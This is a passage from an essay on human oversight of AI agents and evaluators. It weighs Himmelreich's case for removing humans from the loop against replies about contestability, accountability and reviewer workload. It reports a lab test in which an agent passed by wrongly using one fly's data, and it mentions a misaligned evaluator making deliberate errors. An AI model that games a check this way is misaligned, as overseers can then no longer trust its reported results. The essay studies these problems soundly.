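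In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed, then averaged those results. Instead it used one fly's data for the whole group. By chance, that fly was close to the true average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they read the agent's steps. An evaluator that checked only the result would have approved a method that could fail badly on other flies.

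An agent that moves data between programming languages can also shift every label by one video frame, because some languages count from zero and others from one. This error is even harder to see, since the code still runs and the graph still looks right.

Reading through an agent's steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At an ordinary reading speed, checking that one answer would take half an hour. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

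The laboratory case shows how people miss errors, but one site can't show how often they do. The scientists also knew the right method and had set the task as a test, advantages that most users lack. Even a perfect audit after the fact can't undo a permanent loss, though it can prevent the next one. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to show people a few signs that something is going wrong while they can still act. One scientist used a simple graph to check the analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph didn't, he knew at a glance that the analysis had failed.

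### The case for removing the human

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk on joint work, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight as a general prescription. He claims that people who get advice from an AI tend to mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice least when it would help them most. He thinks people who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI, just as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens. If they don't, he argues, others may make that commitment for them.

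This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, but the two can occur together. The testers in Anthropic's study accepted too much because they weren't really judging the commands, while Himmelreich's decision-makers do judge but are too confident in the result. In both cases, people can't reliably tell when to step in.

Suppose an AI is right in 85% of hard cases and a person alone in 65%. If the person overrules the AI in half of the hard cases, chosen no better than at random, the combined accuracy is 75%, so a commitment to follow the AI would remove two fifths of the errors. But someone has to know that the AI is better on the hard cases, and for many evaluations nobody does. The commitment also removes any chance of catching a fault that affects a whole category, or a deliberate error by a misaligned evaluator. Himmelreich claims only that humans should be out of the loop in some situations.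 The commitment best suits frequent decisions with known outcomes, where a company can measure both accuracies and reverse the commitment if the AI gets worse.

### What people add besides accuracy

One reply to Himmelreich is that the right to contest a decision doesn't depend on human reviewers being better judges than the AI. The person affected often knows something that neither the reviewer nor the AI knows. A woman refused a loan may know that the debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name. Once she points this out, the reviewer can check that specific fact, which is much easier than finding an unknown error among thousands of verdicts.

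Contesting decisions reveals false rejections but leaves false acceptances hidden, because people object when a bank turns them down but nobody complains about getting a loan they shouldn't have. The person also has to know that a decision was made and be able to put in the effort to challenge it. A challenge comes after the decision, so it can only repair what is still reversible and can't help the family in the white van.

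A second reply is about responsibility. If a human approves each decision, someone can answer for it. Santoro thinks armed forces can keep that accountability without a last-minute approval, because military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. The same distinctions could apply to whoever designed, bought, tested or deployed the system. Passi and Singh warn that otherwise the person who clicked "approve" becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had no real power to prevent. A company that can blame its reviewer also has less reason to fix its evaluator.

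The last reply is that most of the evidence against human approval is sound, but the reviewers failed because of the conditions they worked in. The testers who approved dangerous commands were clicking through requests in the middle of other work. Passi and Singh argue that anyone who assigns people to oversight must also give them the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and the EU's AI Act will require most of that for high-risk uses. A company can also test its reviewers by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests into their work, as Anthropic did.

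Giving reviewers proper conditions takes a lot of staff time, even if only a small share of actions need approval. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, so 800 need approval. At five minutes each, the approvals would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight people can do in eight-hour shifts. One person doing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 36 seconds for each.
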